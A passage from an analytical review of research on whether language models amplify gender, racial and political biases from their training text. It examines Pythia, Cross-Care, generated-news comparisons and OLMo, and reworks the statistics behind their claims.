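Bordia and Bowman's attempt to reduce bias also suggests that the corpus is not the only influence. They added a term to the training objective that penalizes gender information in the model's word embeddings. On Penn Treebank, a weak penalty lowered the average size of the scores from 0.74 to 0.63, while the strongest raised it to 0.84, slightly above the training text's score. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed between 62 and 64 at all penalty strengths. Models trained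 on the same corpus can therefore predict text almost equally well but have noticeably different associations, although some of the variation may be noise between training runs.

Bommasani and Liang tested a stronger model, the medium-sized version of GPT-2. They measured gender bias for eight professions in the training text, in the model's internal representations of that text, and in 250,000 samples that the model wrote without a prompt. Sampling without a prompt is close to the theoretical case at the start of this section, and it avoids the mismatched contexts that affected the studies of image generators.

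They conclude that the representations amplified the bias in the training text but that the samples were marginally less biased than the training text. The second finding amounts to almost no change, since the eight published differences between the samples and the training text range from −0.119 to 0.049 and average −0.010. The same program counted words in both texts, so counting errors should largely cancel out. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-2 roughly reproduces the bias of its corpus when it generates text freely.

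The finding about the representations is less secure. The average difference from the training text is 0.047, and five of the eight differences are positive. But a representation contains no words to count, so Bommasani and Liang trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the representation which gender a person would associate with the profession in that passage. Word counts and probes can give different results even when the model adds no bias. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, the average distance from an even split was 0.27 by word count, 0.30 by a probe on BERT and 0.38 according to human readers, so the choice of method alone can produce a gap more than twice the supposed amplification in GPT-2.

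Bommasani and Liang suggest that a bias could be present in a model's representations but not appear in its output until the model is trained further for a particular task. This would matter because developers rarely release a model without such training. To show that it happens, researchers would need to measure the same model's output before and after the further training.

### Diseases and demographic groups in the Pile

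In medicine, a model can be compared with both its corpus and the world, because health surveys record who has which disease. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) searched the Pile for 89 diseases and counted how often words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups appeared within 50 to 250 tokens of each. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile, with ten sentence patterns such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For each disease, they ranked the groups by each model's scores for the completed sentences.

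To compare rankings, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six groups form 15 pairs. If two rankings agree on 12 of them and disagree on three, tau is 0.6.

Chen and colleagues report that the models' scores follow the differences between groups in the Pile, whatever the size or type of model, but differ substantially from the real prevalence of the diseases. This suggests that much of the gap between the models and the world already existed between the corpus and the world. The comparison with real prevalence covers fewer diseases than the comparison with the corpus, because only 15 of the 89 diseases had suitable official statistics. For more than two-thirds of the diseases, published studies used standards too different for their results to be combined.

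However, a model can exaggerate every difference between groups without changing their order, so agreement in order, like the rank correlations discussed earlier, cannot show whether the model amplifies bias.

Rankings can also agree because some group names are more common than others. A common name will tend to appear near almost any disease in the corpus, and a model will tend to give it a high score in almost any sentence. To remove this effect, a researcher could compare each group's count for one disease with its average across all diseases, and do the same with the model's scores. The counts also include false matches, such as "white" in "white blood cells". Chen and colleagues tried software that could separate such uses from references to race, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size. The test sentences contain no such ambiguity, so the counts and the model's scores do not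 measure exactly the same thing.

A later medical study, *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), compares models trained on the same text. It introduces a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and reports how readily models would prescribe opioids to patients from different groups. Models trained on this corpus overprescribed for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients, and underprescribed for elderly patients. The patterns varied with the type of model as well as with the corpus, often unpredictably. If two types of model learn different associations from the same text, at least one must have departed from it. The study concludes that models "potentially amplify" the biases in their data. That caution is appropriate because differences between models do not show whether any of them exaggerated an association.

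### Changing the training text

An experiment that alters the corpus can show whether the text causes a model's bias, while comparing the model with its corpus shows only whether they match. *Pythia* started from saved versions of four models and repeated the last 7% of their training, about 21 billion tokens. The text and its order were the same, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers also repeated the last 21%. They then tested the models on WinoBias, which measures which pronoun a model chooses for a worker in a sentence, and CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one.

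Bias fell on both tests, generally by more in larger models, and the models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Because only the pronouns changed, they must be the cause. Comparing two separate corpora could not have shown this, since they would differ in many other ways.

The effect was large for how little text was changed. Suppose 30% of the gendered pronouns in the whole corpus were feminine, spread evenly through training. Replacing the masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training would raise the overall share only to 35%. Yet the largest model's bias on WinoBias changed direction. Text near the end of training seems to affect the model more than its share of the corpus would suggest, so a count over the whole corpus can be the wrong reference for a model whose data changed during training. If a developer trained mainly on web pages and finished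 with textbooks, the model could appear to amplify the average bias of the corpus when it had largely adapted to the textbooks.

The experiment does not measure amplification itself. The swap also changed two things at once, because it removed masculine pronouns instead of exchanging the genders. In the altered text, both nurses and engineers were always "she". A model trained on it could have become more likely to write "she" about everyone, which would make the model look less stereotyped for engineers and more stereotyped for nurses.

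A better test of amplification would change the corpus by several known amounts. For example, researchers could raise the share of feminine pronouns near "engineer" from 20% to 30% and then 40%, and see whether the model's share rose by the same number of points, by more or by less. *Pythia* proposes repeated partial training to study amplification, and its public data and saved model versions make such a test possible.

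Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, added text to a corpus instead of altering what was there. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 1,000 short stereotyped sentences and mixed either all or a third of them into about 1.5 million sentences from Wikipedia. They then trained n-gram models and transformers on the result. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same few preceding words in the corpus. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, learns to combine information from all the preceding text.

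The bias score is the share of CrowS-Pairs items for which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 0.5 is neutral. The added sentences raised the n-gram models' scores by only about 0.005 to 0.01. The scores of small transformers changed much more, but those of larger transformers modelled on GPT-2 did not.

| Stereotyped sentences added | Small transformers | Larger transformers |
|---|---|---|
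| None | 0.433 | 0.513 |
| A third | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| All 1,000 | 0.524 | 0.491 |

The rise from 0.433 to 0.524 is large for sentences that made up 0.07% of the data. But the small transformers started below 0.5, so most of the change brought them closer to neutral. The larger models' scores fell slightly, by less than they varied between settings. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that capacity makes a model more robust, although the larger models still had only 12 to 14 million parameters. By contrast, *Pythia* compared models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that a change in the data generally affected the larger ones more.

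The experiment shows that the two kinds of model differ in sensitivity, but not that either was more biased than its training text. The 1,000 additions were only 0.07% of all the sentences, but they could have been a large proportion of those that describe a group's supposed character, because Wikipedia contains few such sentences. The bias score also counts how often a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, not how strongly, and the same score does not exist for the corpus.

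Kabir and colleagues also report that models most strongly "amplified" bias about sexual orientation. This is another loose use of the word, since they compared scores between categories of bias. The score for sexual orientation could be higher because the corpus contained more such bias or because the test items were easier to prefer.

When the training data contained only 1,000 ordinary sentences and the 1,000 stereotyped ones, the scores stayed low, even though half the text was stereotyped. They passed 0.5 only when the researchers added far more ordinary text. This result fits the image experiments. The models apparently had to learn the language before they could learn the stereotypes.

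### Training on a model's own output

As language models produce more of the text online, future training corpora will contain more model output. If each model exaggerates a bias slightly and the next model learns from the result, small errors can accumulate. Decoding alone can cause this. If each model fits its training data perfectly and generates text at a temperature of 0.5, and the next model trains only on that text, a share of 70% becomes 84% after one round, 97% after two and 99.9% after three. At a temperature of 1, the share would change only by chance. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares such chains of models to human culture, which each generation learns from the one before.

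Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, ran this kind of chain on American political news. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. This model generated a new set of articles by continuing successive pieces of the originals, and they trained the next model on that set. They repeated this for ten rounds. They classified the political leaning of each text with a classifier trained on other articles from the same collection.

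Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning, 47.9% were centrist and about 5% were left-leaning. After training on the balanced articles, the right-leaning share rose to 53.7%. This first rise is not amplification of the fine-tuning data, because those articles had no lean. In the later rounds each model learned from text that already leaned right, and the right-leaning share kept growing, reaching 67.6% in the sixth round before it levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so the left-leaning articles had almost disappeared. The right-leaning share rose by 14 points, whereas six rounds would typically have moved it by about three points if each model had only copied the previous share, with 1,518 articles drawn at random each time.

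It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from training. The models generated their text deterministically so that the experiment would be reproducible. This removes less likely options at every step, so the next model learns from text without them. Repeating the experiment with sampling at a temperature of 1 would separate the effect of decoding from that of training.

The classifier may also be a source of error. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, but it was tested on articles written by people. GPT-2's text became less coherent over the rounds, and if the classifier tends to label incoherent text as right-leaning, part of the apparent shift would come from the loss of quality. People could check this by judging the political leaning of a sample of articles from each round without knowing which round they came from.

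Researchers call the general loss of quality in such chains model collapse. The usual explanation is sampling error, in which rare words and ideas fail to appear in one round's output, so the next model never learns them. In the final version of their paper, published in December 2025, Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification is a different process. Their simulations show that a bias can grow even without sampling error, as it does in the temperature example above, where the growth is entirely predictable.

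Wang and colleagues' experiments with remedies support the distinction between growing bias and declining text quality, but less firmly. They tried training each model longer so that it fitted its data more closely, keeping some real articles in every round, and adding new text to the earlier data instead of replacing it. In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, they reported that the last two remedies reduced both problems. In later versions, they conclude that bias can keep growing even when text quality holds up. For example, keeping real articles worked against both problems when the chain began with balanced articles, but did not stop the bias when it began with only centrist ones. If this remedy protects quality in both cases but limits bias in only one, the two problems cannot be identical.

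Wang and colleagues also looked for the two processes inside the model. They tracked 9,216 of GPT-2's neurons across 66 fine-tuned versions and tested whether changes in each neuron correlated with changes in political leaning or text quality. The neurons significantly correlated with political leaning were largely distinct from those correlated with text quality, which they interpret as a sign of different mechanisms. But at the 5% level, about 460 neurons would pass each test by chance, and two sets of chance results would also have little overlap. A more convincing test would be to switch off the neurons linked to political leaning and check whether the bias stops growing while text quality stays the same.

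## Generated news compared with the original articles

Researchers can compare a model with the press more closely by giving it the headline of a real article and comparing the article it writes with the journalist's. Both texts then cover roughly the same subject, which isn't guaranteed when the comparison is with the press in general. Women are about a quarter of the people in the news worldwide, but an article headlined "Argentina Wins the 2022 World Cup, Defeating France" should mention very few. A model that wrote almost entirely about men under that headline would look biased compared with the worldwide figure, but not compared with the original article.

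A headline leaves out most of what the journalist knew. A journalist who writes that a judge will announce her decision on Friday knows that the judge is a woman, but a model given only the headline generates the pronoun without that information. Even if a third of the judges in the model's articles were women, as in its training text, it would still get the gender of many individual judges wrong.

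A difference in bias between the generated article and the original is not necessarily amplification, because the original article is not the training corpus. Researchers often choose articles published after the model's training ended, so that the model can't have memorised them.

### Seven models and 8,629 headlines

*Bias of AI-Generated Content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2023) used 4,860 articles from *The New York Times* and 3,769 from Reuters, published between December 2022 and April 2023. The researchers chose these outlets for their reputation for accuracy and treated the articles as a stand-in for unbiased text. Seven models each wrote an article for every headline: Grover (a 2019 model built to generate news), GPT-2, two sizes of GPT-3 (curie and davinci), ChatGPT, a Cohere model, and the smallest LLaMA model.

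For gender, they counted 20 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "women", and 20 male ones. If f is the female share of these words in an article, then

distance = |f(generated) − f(original)|

The average distance between paired articles ranged from 0.15 for ChatGPT to 0.32 for GPT-2. These averages include only pairs in which both articles contained at least one gendered word. For ChatGPT, only 3,594 of the 8,629 pairs met this condition.

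A second measure used only the pairs in which the original contained words referring to women. The generated article had a lower female share than the original in 56% of these pairs for both sizes of GPT-3, and in 74% for Grover. Where the share fell, it fell by an average of 24 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model. Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models discriminate against women. These measures cover only under-representation, not what the articles associate women with.

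### Two unbiased articles also differ

An absolute distance can't be negative, so differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose two journalists cover the same event, each uses four gendered words, and each word is equally likely to be male or female, independently of the others. Neither journalist is biased. But if one uses three female words and the other uses one, the distance is 0.5. With k gendered words in each article, the average distance is

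C(2k, k) / 4ᵏ

where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. For four words this is 70/256, or 0.27, which is higher than the figure for every model except GPT-2. For ten words it is 0.18, and for 20 it is 0.13.

The distance expected by chance could be larger or smaller for real articles than in this example. Most gendered words in an article refer to a few people, so ten words may carry little more information than one or two, which increases the chance distance. But the headline often determines who those people are, which reduces it. An article about men's football, for example, will use almost entirely male words whoever writes it. The chance distance for these articles is therefore unknown, and a measured distance of 0.15 could reflect a lot of bias or none. The published confidence intervals don't resolve this, because they describe how precisely the study measured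 the average distance, not how far that average exceeds the distance between two unbiased texts.

The generated articles were shorter than the originals, which increases the chance distance. The originals averaged 675 words, while the generated articles averaged between 208 (LLaMA) and 575 (Grover), depending on the model. In the example of the two journalists, the chance distance is 0.20 if both articles have eight gendered words, but 0.28 if one has eight and the other has three.

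Length does not explain the ranking of the models, though. Grover wrote almost twice as much as ChatGPT and still had a larger distance. LLaMA and the smaller GPT-3 wrote equally short articles, but their distances were 0.23 and 0.19. The differences between models are probably real, but they may reflect accuracy more than fairness. A model that better infers from a headline whom the story is about will also have a smaller distance.

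### Starting from articles that mention women

The second measure shows the direction of the change, but it includes only original articles that contain words referring to women. Some of these have an unusually high female share by chance, so a new article on the same subject will tend to have a lower one. This is the regression to the mean described earlier for rare words.

Suppose an original article has eight gendered words, the generated article has three, and every word in both has a 30% chance of being female. Among pairs whose original contains female words, the female share will be lower in the generated article 56% of the time, by an average of 24 points. ChatGPT's figures were 57% and 24.5 points. The share falls this often partly because the selection excludes originals with no female words, and partly because an article with only three gendered words has no female ones 34% of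 the time. An unbiased writer could therefore produce figures like ChatGPT's, though this invented example can't establish whether ChatGPT is biased.

Grover's 74% is harder to explain this way, because its articles were nearly as long as the originals. If both articles had eight gendered words, an unbiased writer would lower the female share in only 42% of the selected pairs.

The sentiment results have a similar problem. Fang and colleagues scored the sentences about women from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). For six of the seven models, fewer than half of the generated articles were more negative about women than the original. For ChatGPT the figure was 39.5%, so in about 60% of cases its sentences about women were at least as positive as the journalist's. The study then reports the average change in sentiment only for the articles in which sentiment fell, so that average has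 to be negative whatever the model does.

### The average change in women's share

The published figures contain enough information to work out the average change in women's share across all pairs. The average distance multiplied by the number of pairs gives the total of all changes, up and down. The average fall multiplied by the number of articles with a fall gives the total of the falls. Everything else must be a rise, so

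average change = (total of all changes − 2 × total of the falls) / number of pairs

For ChatGPT, the sizes of all the changes, whether rises or falls, add up to 0.1536 × 3,594 = 552. The falls account for 0.245 × 1,158 = 284 of this, and the rises for the other 268. The average change is therefore (268 − 284) / 3,594 = −0.004, or −0.4 percentage points.

| Model | Average distance | Pairs with a lower female share, if the original had women's words | Average change in female share, all pairs |
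|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.24 | 74% | −7.3 points |
| GPT-2 | 0.32 | 69% | −1.0 |
| GPT-3 curie | 0.19 | 56% | +1.2 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.17 | 56% | −0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 0.15 | 57% | −0.4 |
| Cohere | 0.20 | 59% | −0.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.23 | 62% | −0.4 |

The published confidence intervals imply margins of error of about one point for the last column, so only Grover clearly reduced women's share. The other six models often got the gender balance of individual articles wrong, but their errors nearly cancelled out because women's share fell in some articles and rose in others, including some whose originals had no women's words. This result supports a much weaker claim than the study's conclusion about discrimination against women.

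Fang and colleagues also sorted the text into 250 topics and labelled a topic female or male if it came up unusually often in sentences about women or men. This time they included originals that don't mention women, and the female share was lower than in the originals in only 26% to 41% of the generated articles. By the same calculation as before, the share of female topics rose by an average of 3 to 11 points in five of the models and fell only in Grover and GPT-2. These figures are less reliable than the word counts, because the researchers appear to have labelled the topics separately for each model's text.

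For race, the study reports the direction of the change itself. It compares the shares of words for white, Black and Asian people.

| Average change, percentage points | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | +20.1 | −11.7 | −8.3 |
| GPT-2 | +3.6 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 curie | +4.7 | −4.1 | −0.6 |
| GPT-3 davinci | +2.5 | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| ChatGPT | +2.4 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| Cohere | +2.6 | −2.7 | +0.1 |
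| LLaMA-7B | +2.7 | −2.8 | +0.2 |

Every change for white and Black people is statistically significant, but for Asian people, only the changes for Grover and GPT-2 are. The average change for Black people was only about two points, much less than ChatGPT's absolute distance of 0.23 for race might suggest. The average change is better evidence of bias because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out in it, and the change was in the same direction for all seven models.

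The drop in mentions of Black people may be due to fame as much as race. The study counted the word "black" only in phrases such as "black teacher", and it also counted the names of 27,453 people whose race the researchers had looked up on Wikipedia. The events were too recent for the models to have learned about them, so a model could name only people who were already well known or invent people, whose names weren't counted because they have no Wikipedia page. If well-known people are more often white than the people in the day's news, the white share would rise. Readers would still see fewer Black people, but giving the model the facts of the story might correct much of the drop.

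The researchers also told the models to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, the view that puts men at the centre. ChatGPT refused 89% of these requests. In 64% of the articles it did write, the female share was lower than in the original, compared with 57% under the ordinary prompt. The headlines ChatGPT accepted may be unusual, so a fair comparison would use the articles it wrote for the same headlines under the ordinary prompt.

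### A second human article

A second article on each event, by another journalist, would make it possible to measure the chance distance instead of guessing it. If the two journalists' articles differed by 0.14 on average, ChatGPT's distance of 0.15 would be unremarkable. If they differed by 0.05, most of ChatGPT's distance would need an explanation other than chance.

Fang and colleagues do not report such a figure. They do note that newspapers may be biased in what they choose to cover. They argue that using the newspapers' own headlines holds this choice constant, so the comparison shows only how models present the same facts. But a headline contains few of the facts, and choosing whom to interview is also a choice about coverage. Their collection may already allow a better test, since it includes articles from both outlets for three weeks in April 2023, when both must have covered many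 of the same events.

Adding a second human baseline can change the conclusion. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) examined masculine generics, masculine words used for people of any gender. All the models used them more often than the writers of one human dataset, but about as often as the writers of another. Compared with only the first dataset, the models would have seemed more biased than people.

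A second journalist would still know more than the model, so the closest control would be people who write from the headline alone. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) say they would have preferred this comparison, but it would have cost too much.

### Pronouns in opening paragraphs

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues compared model-generated text with the opening paragraphs of 13,371 *New York Times* articles from October 2023 to January 2024. They gave six base models each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and let them continue for up to 200 tokens. They then counted the masculine and feminine pronouns in each set of texts.

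| Text | Male pronouns per female pronoun | Female share |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 1.71 | 36.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 1.64 | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.74 | 36.5% |
| LLaMA, four sizes | 1.86 to 1.89 | 34.6% to 35.0% |

The ratio is calculated from totals, so errors in individual articles can cancel out, which avoids the problem with absolute distances. Five of the six models used relatively more male pronouns than the journalists did, but the largest difference in the female share is just over two percentage points. The study reports that the LLaMA ratios are 14% to 17% above the human ratio, but the correct range is 9% to 11%. The published percentages seem to come from subtracting the human ratio from each LLaMA ratio and multiplying by 100, without dividing by the human ratio.

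The decoding settings could explain a rise of this size. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely words. In a single context with 1.71 male pronouns for each female one, that temperature alone would raise the ratio to 2.15. The models could therefore have learned the newspaper's proportions exactly and still produced more male pronouns. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues also warn that the models may use generic "he" more often than journalists do. They tested several other differences for statistical significance, but not the difference in pronoun ratios.

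The models' results differed even though the prompts and settings were the same. The four LLaMA models range from 7 to 65 billion parameters but have almost identical ratios, while Falcon, which is the size of the smallest LLaMA, falls on the other side of the human figure. The developers trained the two families on different text, so the corpora may differ in their gender balance, but the headline design can't show whether they do.

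### Political slant before and after post-training

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News Articles*, gave the models journalists' summaries instead of headlines, which provides more of the facts. The summaries came from 2,100 articles, 300 on each of seven subjects, including politics, religion, guns and sport. Nine models each wrote three versions of every article, one prompted to be left-wing, one right-wing and one with no political leaning specified, for a total of 56,700 texts.

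A classifier estimated the probability that each article was right-wing or left-wing. The measure was the change from the original:

shift = (P_right − P_left) for the generated article − (P_right − P_left) for the original

A negative shift is a move to the left. The base models stayed close to the originals but leaned slightly left. Most post-trained models moved clearly to the left even when the prompt did not mention politics, and GPT-4 moved the most. Gemma Instruct, a small model from Google, hardly moved. When prompted for right-wing articles, most models moved only as far as the centre.

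The subtraction removes a classifier's bias if the classifier makes the same error on both texts. The errors may differ, because models write in a more uniform style than journalists do, and a classifier trained on human articles could mistake features of that style for signs of political leaning. To address this risk, Trhlik and Stenetorp averaged two classifiers that leaned in opposite directions, then repeated the analysis with five language models as judges. The overall pattern held, though the judges were also biased. Llama 2-Chat, for example, tended to rate articles as right-wing, especially its own.

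A model can shift articles to the left without making them left-wing. If the originals leaned slightly to the right, a model that always wrote neutral articles would have a negative shift. Looking only at the generated articles' scores would show whether they are left-wing, but it would bring back the classifier's bias that the subtraction was meant to remove.

The contrast between base and post-trained models fits the evidence from earlier sections that post-training can change a model's associations, but there are two other possible explanations. The contrast could come from the prompts, since the base models received a text to continue and the post-trained models received an instruction. The base models may also have stayed close to the original articles because they saw some of them in training, as the articles come from a collection published in 2018, before any of the nine models existed.

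### Newer models and newer newspapers

The models in these studies date from 2019 to 2024. *A Feminist Analysis of Gender Bias in Artificially Created and Human News* (2025), a small master's thesis, examined more recent versions of chatbots. It used EuroNews articles on the 2022 men's World Cup to generate similar ones with ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepAI, then compared the two sets by close reading. Both contained some gender bias, but the generated articles gave readers more context about how inequality harms marginalised groups. A careful reader could rate a model higher for adding such context, even if a count of pronouns showed no difference.

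Newer models may also avoid stating gender, as in the talking-animal stories described earlier. Across the 23,800 responses in that study, 57% of the characters had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female (University of Washington, 2026). Fang and colleagues' method would leave out any news articles that avoid gender in this way.

ScienceAlert compares the same stories, which had nearly 19 male animals for each female one, with popular children's books, which had two males for each female. The gap is smaller in the earlier comparison with people who wrote from nearly the same prompt, where the stories had about 11 males for each female and the people's writing had about three.

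Human-written originals are also getting harder to find for news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a detector on several collections of articles and found AI use in about 1% of a collection of opinion pieces and 13.3% of a collection of reporters' work. Nearly all the flagged articles in the latter dated from 2023 to 2025. Ideally, the originals would be published after the model's training data was collected but before AI could have written them. No articles meet both conditions for a model trained in 2025 or 2026.

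### When the news is the training text

If researchers train a model on the news articles themselves, a stronger association in its output than in the articles is amplification by definition, provided that the counting rules and the decoding don't create it. In all the headline studies, a difference between the newspaper and the model's unknown training corpus could produce the same gap. Bordia and Bowman trained a model on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and its output was less biased on average than the articles.

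Florez (2019), in *On the Unintended Social Bias of Training Language Generation Models*, trained three small models on newspaper articles from Chile, Peru and Mexico, with up to 20,000 articles in each dataset. The first was a basic design in which one network processes a text and another generates text. The second added attention, which lets the generating network draw on particular words. The third added a memory in which equal numbers of male, female and neutral words influence each step of training.

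| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Reported amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13.27 | +0.18 |
| With attention | 10.73 | +0.25 |
| With balanced memory | 10.79 | +0.09 |

When the experiment combined news from two countries, amplification was higher for all three designs, between +0.15 and +0.32. The last two models in the table predicted text almost equally well, but one had nearly three times the other's reported amplification. As in Bordia and Bowman's experiments, the training text alone did not determine how strong the bias was.

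But the score does not compare the newspapers with generated articles. It borrows the subtraction from *Men Also Like Shopping* and replaces the counts with similarities between the model's internal representations of words. For "scientist", it is essentially

similarity to "man" / (similarity to "man" + similarity to "woman")

measured once on the training articles and once on articles the model had not seen. Both measurements come from inside the model. A positive result means that the model leans more heavily on gender with unfamiliar text, which could lead it to write more stereotyped articles, but Florez did not count words in its output to find out. The paper also gives no margins of error and does not list the words behind the averages.

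In *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, Nah, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared generated news directly with the original texts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on transcripts from the American television networks CNN and Fox News, using 500 transcripts from each network on each of two topics, abortion and immigration. Each fine-tuned model then wrote the same number of items, starting from only the word "abortion" or "immigration".

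The largest change was in words for ethnic groups in the immigration coverage. Words for white people rose from 38.5% of all such words in the CNN transcripts to 74.6% in the generated text, and from 36.6% to 68.9% for Fox News. The share for Asian people, already the smallest, fell to just over 1% for both networks.

This looks like strong amplification, since white people already had the largest share in the transcripts. However, the researchers let the model choose only among the five most likely words at each step, which can exclude words for the smaller groups. Their word list also includes "White", and they do not mention excluding "White House", which is very common in political news. A model that mentioned the White House more often than the transcripts did would seem to be writing more about white people.

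In the abortion coverage, the ratio of female to male words was higher in the generated text than in the transcripts for CNN, and lower for Fox News. CNN's ratio rose because "woman" went from 6% to 16% of all gendered words, even though "she" fell from 9% to 5%. Pronouns in the transcripts mostly referred to politicians, such as Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while those in the generated text often referred to an unnamed person or woman. Judged only by the number of female words, this would look like progress, although women politicians had largely disappeared. The word list also classes "governor" as male, even when the governor is a woman.

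Three trained coders also read articles and judged whether each was biased. They found bias against women in 17% of the CNN transcripts and 19% of the generated versions, and the difference for Fox News was also small. Bias against immigrants was less common in the generated text than in the originals, at 17% versus 24% for CNN and 23% versus 33% for Fox News. None of these differences was statistically significant. The University of Florida's summary, *Beyond the Byline*, nevertheless reports that the machine-written articles contained less biased content.

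The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The published test statistics fit samples of about 70 articles per group, not 500, and at that size the margin of error for the difference in bias against women is about 13 points. The generated texts also averaged only a little over 500 words, compared with about 2,600 for the CNN immigration transcripts and 4,700 for the Fox News ones, so they had far fewer chances to contain a biased passage.

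Even a perfect measurement would not show whether an association came from the transcripts or from GPT-2's earlier training on the text behind 45 million web links. Some associations must come from that earlier training. Nah and colleagues could have checked by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 before fine-tuning. If three-quarters of the ethnic words already referred to white people at that point, fine-tuning would have failed to replace an old association, which calls for a different remedy than if it had strengthened a new one.

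## Gender and occupation traced through the OLMo models

The text GPT-2 was trained on before any fine-tuning is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can measure which associations it contained. The OLMo models don't have this problem, because the Allen Institute for AI has published their weights (parameters), training data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of the newest family, which covers every stage of training. A researcher can count an association in the text, measure it in the model that learned from that text, and measure it again after each later stage.

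Two studies have each traced gender and occupation bias through part of OLMo's training. *How far can bias go?* compares the original OLMo 7B with its corpus, while Gadhia and colleagues follow OLMo 3 through post-training but do not analyze its pretraining corpus. Their results for the base models point in opposite directions.

### Dolma and OLMo 7B

OLMo 7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma. *How far can bias go?* sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

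The study then tested the base model and two post-trained versions. The SFT version had supervised fine-tuning on the Tulu 2 mixture, a collection of instructions and responses. The Instruct version also had preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, a set of accepted and rejected answers. Each model received 23 prompts per occupation, some neutral and some describing a competent or incompetent worker. Each wrote 50 texts per prompt at each of four decoding settings, which makes just over three million texts in total.

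| | Dolma | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from an even split | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Mean change in women's share since Dolma, points | – | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The distance for an occupation is |f − 0.5|, where f is women's share. Dolma and the Instruct model have the same average distance, but Dolma leans towards men and the Instruct model mostly towards women.

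### Whether the base model amplifies

The study concludes that the base model significantly amplifies gender bias. But 192 of the 220 occupations do not lean female, so a general fall in women's share moves nearly all of them further from an even split. Both measures in the table would change in this way even if the model only under-represented women and did not link gender more closely to occupation.

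The study's figures for 22 occupational sectors allow a better test. For each sector, it gives the distance from an even gender split in Dolma and the change in women's share for each model. Together these give women's approximate shares, if the distance refers to the sector as a whole. That assumption seems right, because the results agree with the separately published distances to within about two points for the base model and five for the Instruct model. The table below leaves out the SFT model because its figures conflict (for administrative support, one table implies a distance of 0.06 and another gives 0.24).

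| Women's share, selected sectors | Dolma | Base model | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% | 6% | 23% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
| Transportation | 20% | 9% | 42% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 9% | 30% |
| Life and social science | 26% | 21% | 78% |
| Law | 29% | 20% | 73% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | 28% | 78% |
| Cleaning | 52% | 55% | 81% |
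| Personal care | 58% | 52% | 76% |

The base model follows Dolma closely, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 22 sectors. Sectors that were 10 points apart in Dolma were about 11.5 points apart in the model's output, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 13. In log odds, the slope is about 1.4. This is some sign of amplification beyond the general fall in women's share, but it is much weaker than the headline figures suggest.

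The counting rule could have produced most of the 7.3-point fall in women's average share across the sectors. The study counted single words in Dolma but whole texts of one gender in the output, and this mismatch raises the odds to a power, as described earlier. With a power of 1.5, the mismatch alone would lower women's average share by about 6 points. With a power of 1.2, which would apply if most of the words in a text referred to the same person, the fall would be only about 3 points. The study did not measure how independent the words were, so the size of the error is unknown.

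Discarding mixed texts can also lower women's share directly. Suppose 30% of a model's texts are about women. If 30% of those also mention a man, such as a husband, but only 15% of the texts about men mention a woman, discarding the mixed texts lowers women's share to 26%. Pronouns in Dolma that refer to someone other than the worker would also add to the apparent amplification.

Decoding may also have caused some of the fall. The published shares average over four settings, and only one samples from the model's full probabilities at a temperature of 1. The others use a temperature of 0.7 or exclude unlikely words. The study reports that decoding and prompt type had little practical effect, because together they explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But most of that variation is between occupations. If the shares have a standard deviation of 20 points, two equally common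 settings could differ by almost 7 points and still explain only 3% of the variation. Results for the temperature of 1 alone would show how much of the fall comes from decoding.

The evidence from the few sectors that lean female is also inconclusive. Amplification should have raised women's share in them, but the share rose in cleaning and fell in personal care. The safest reading is that OLMo 7B copied the order of occupations in its corpus and produced fewer texts about women than the corpus share would predict. The evidence that it strengthened the link between gender and occupation is weak.

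### What fine-tuning and preference data added

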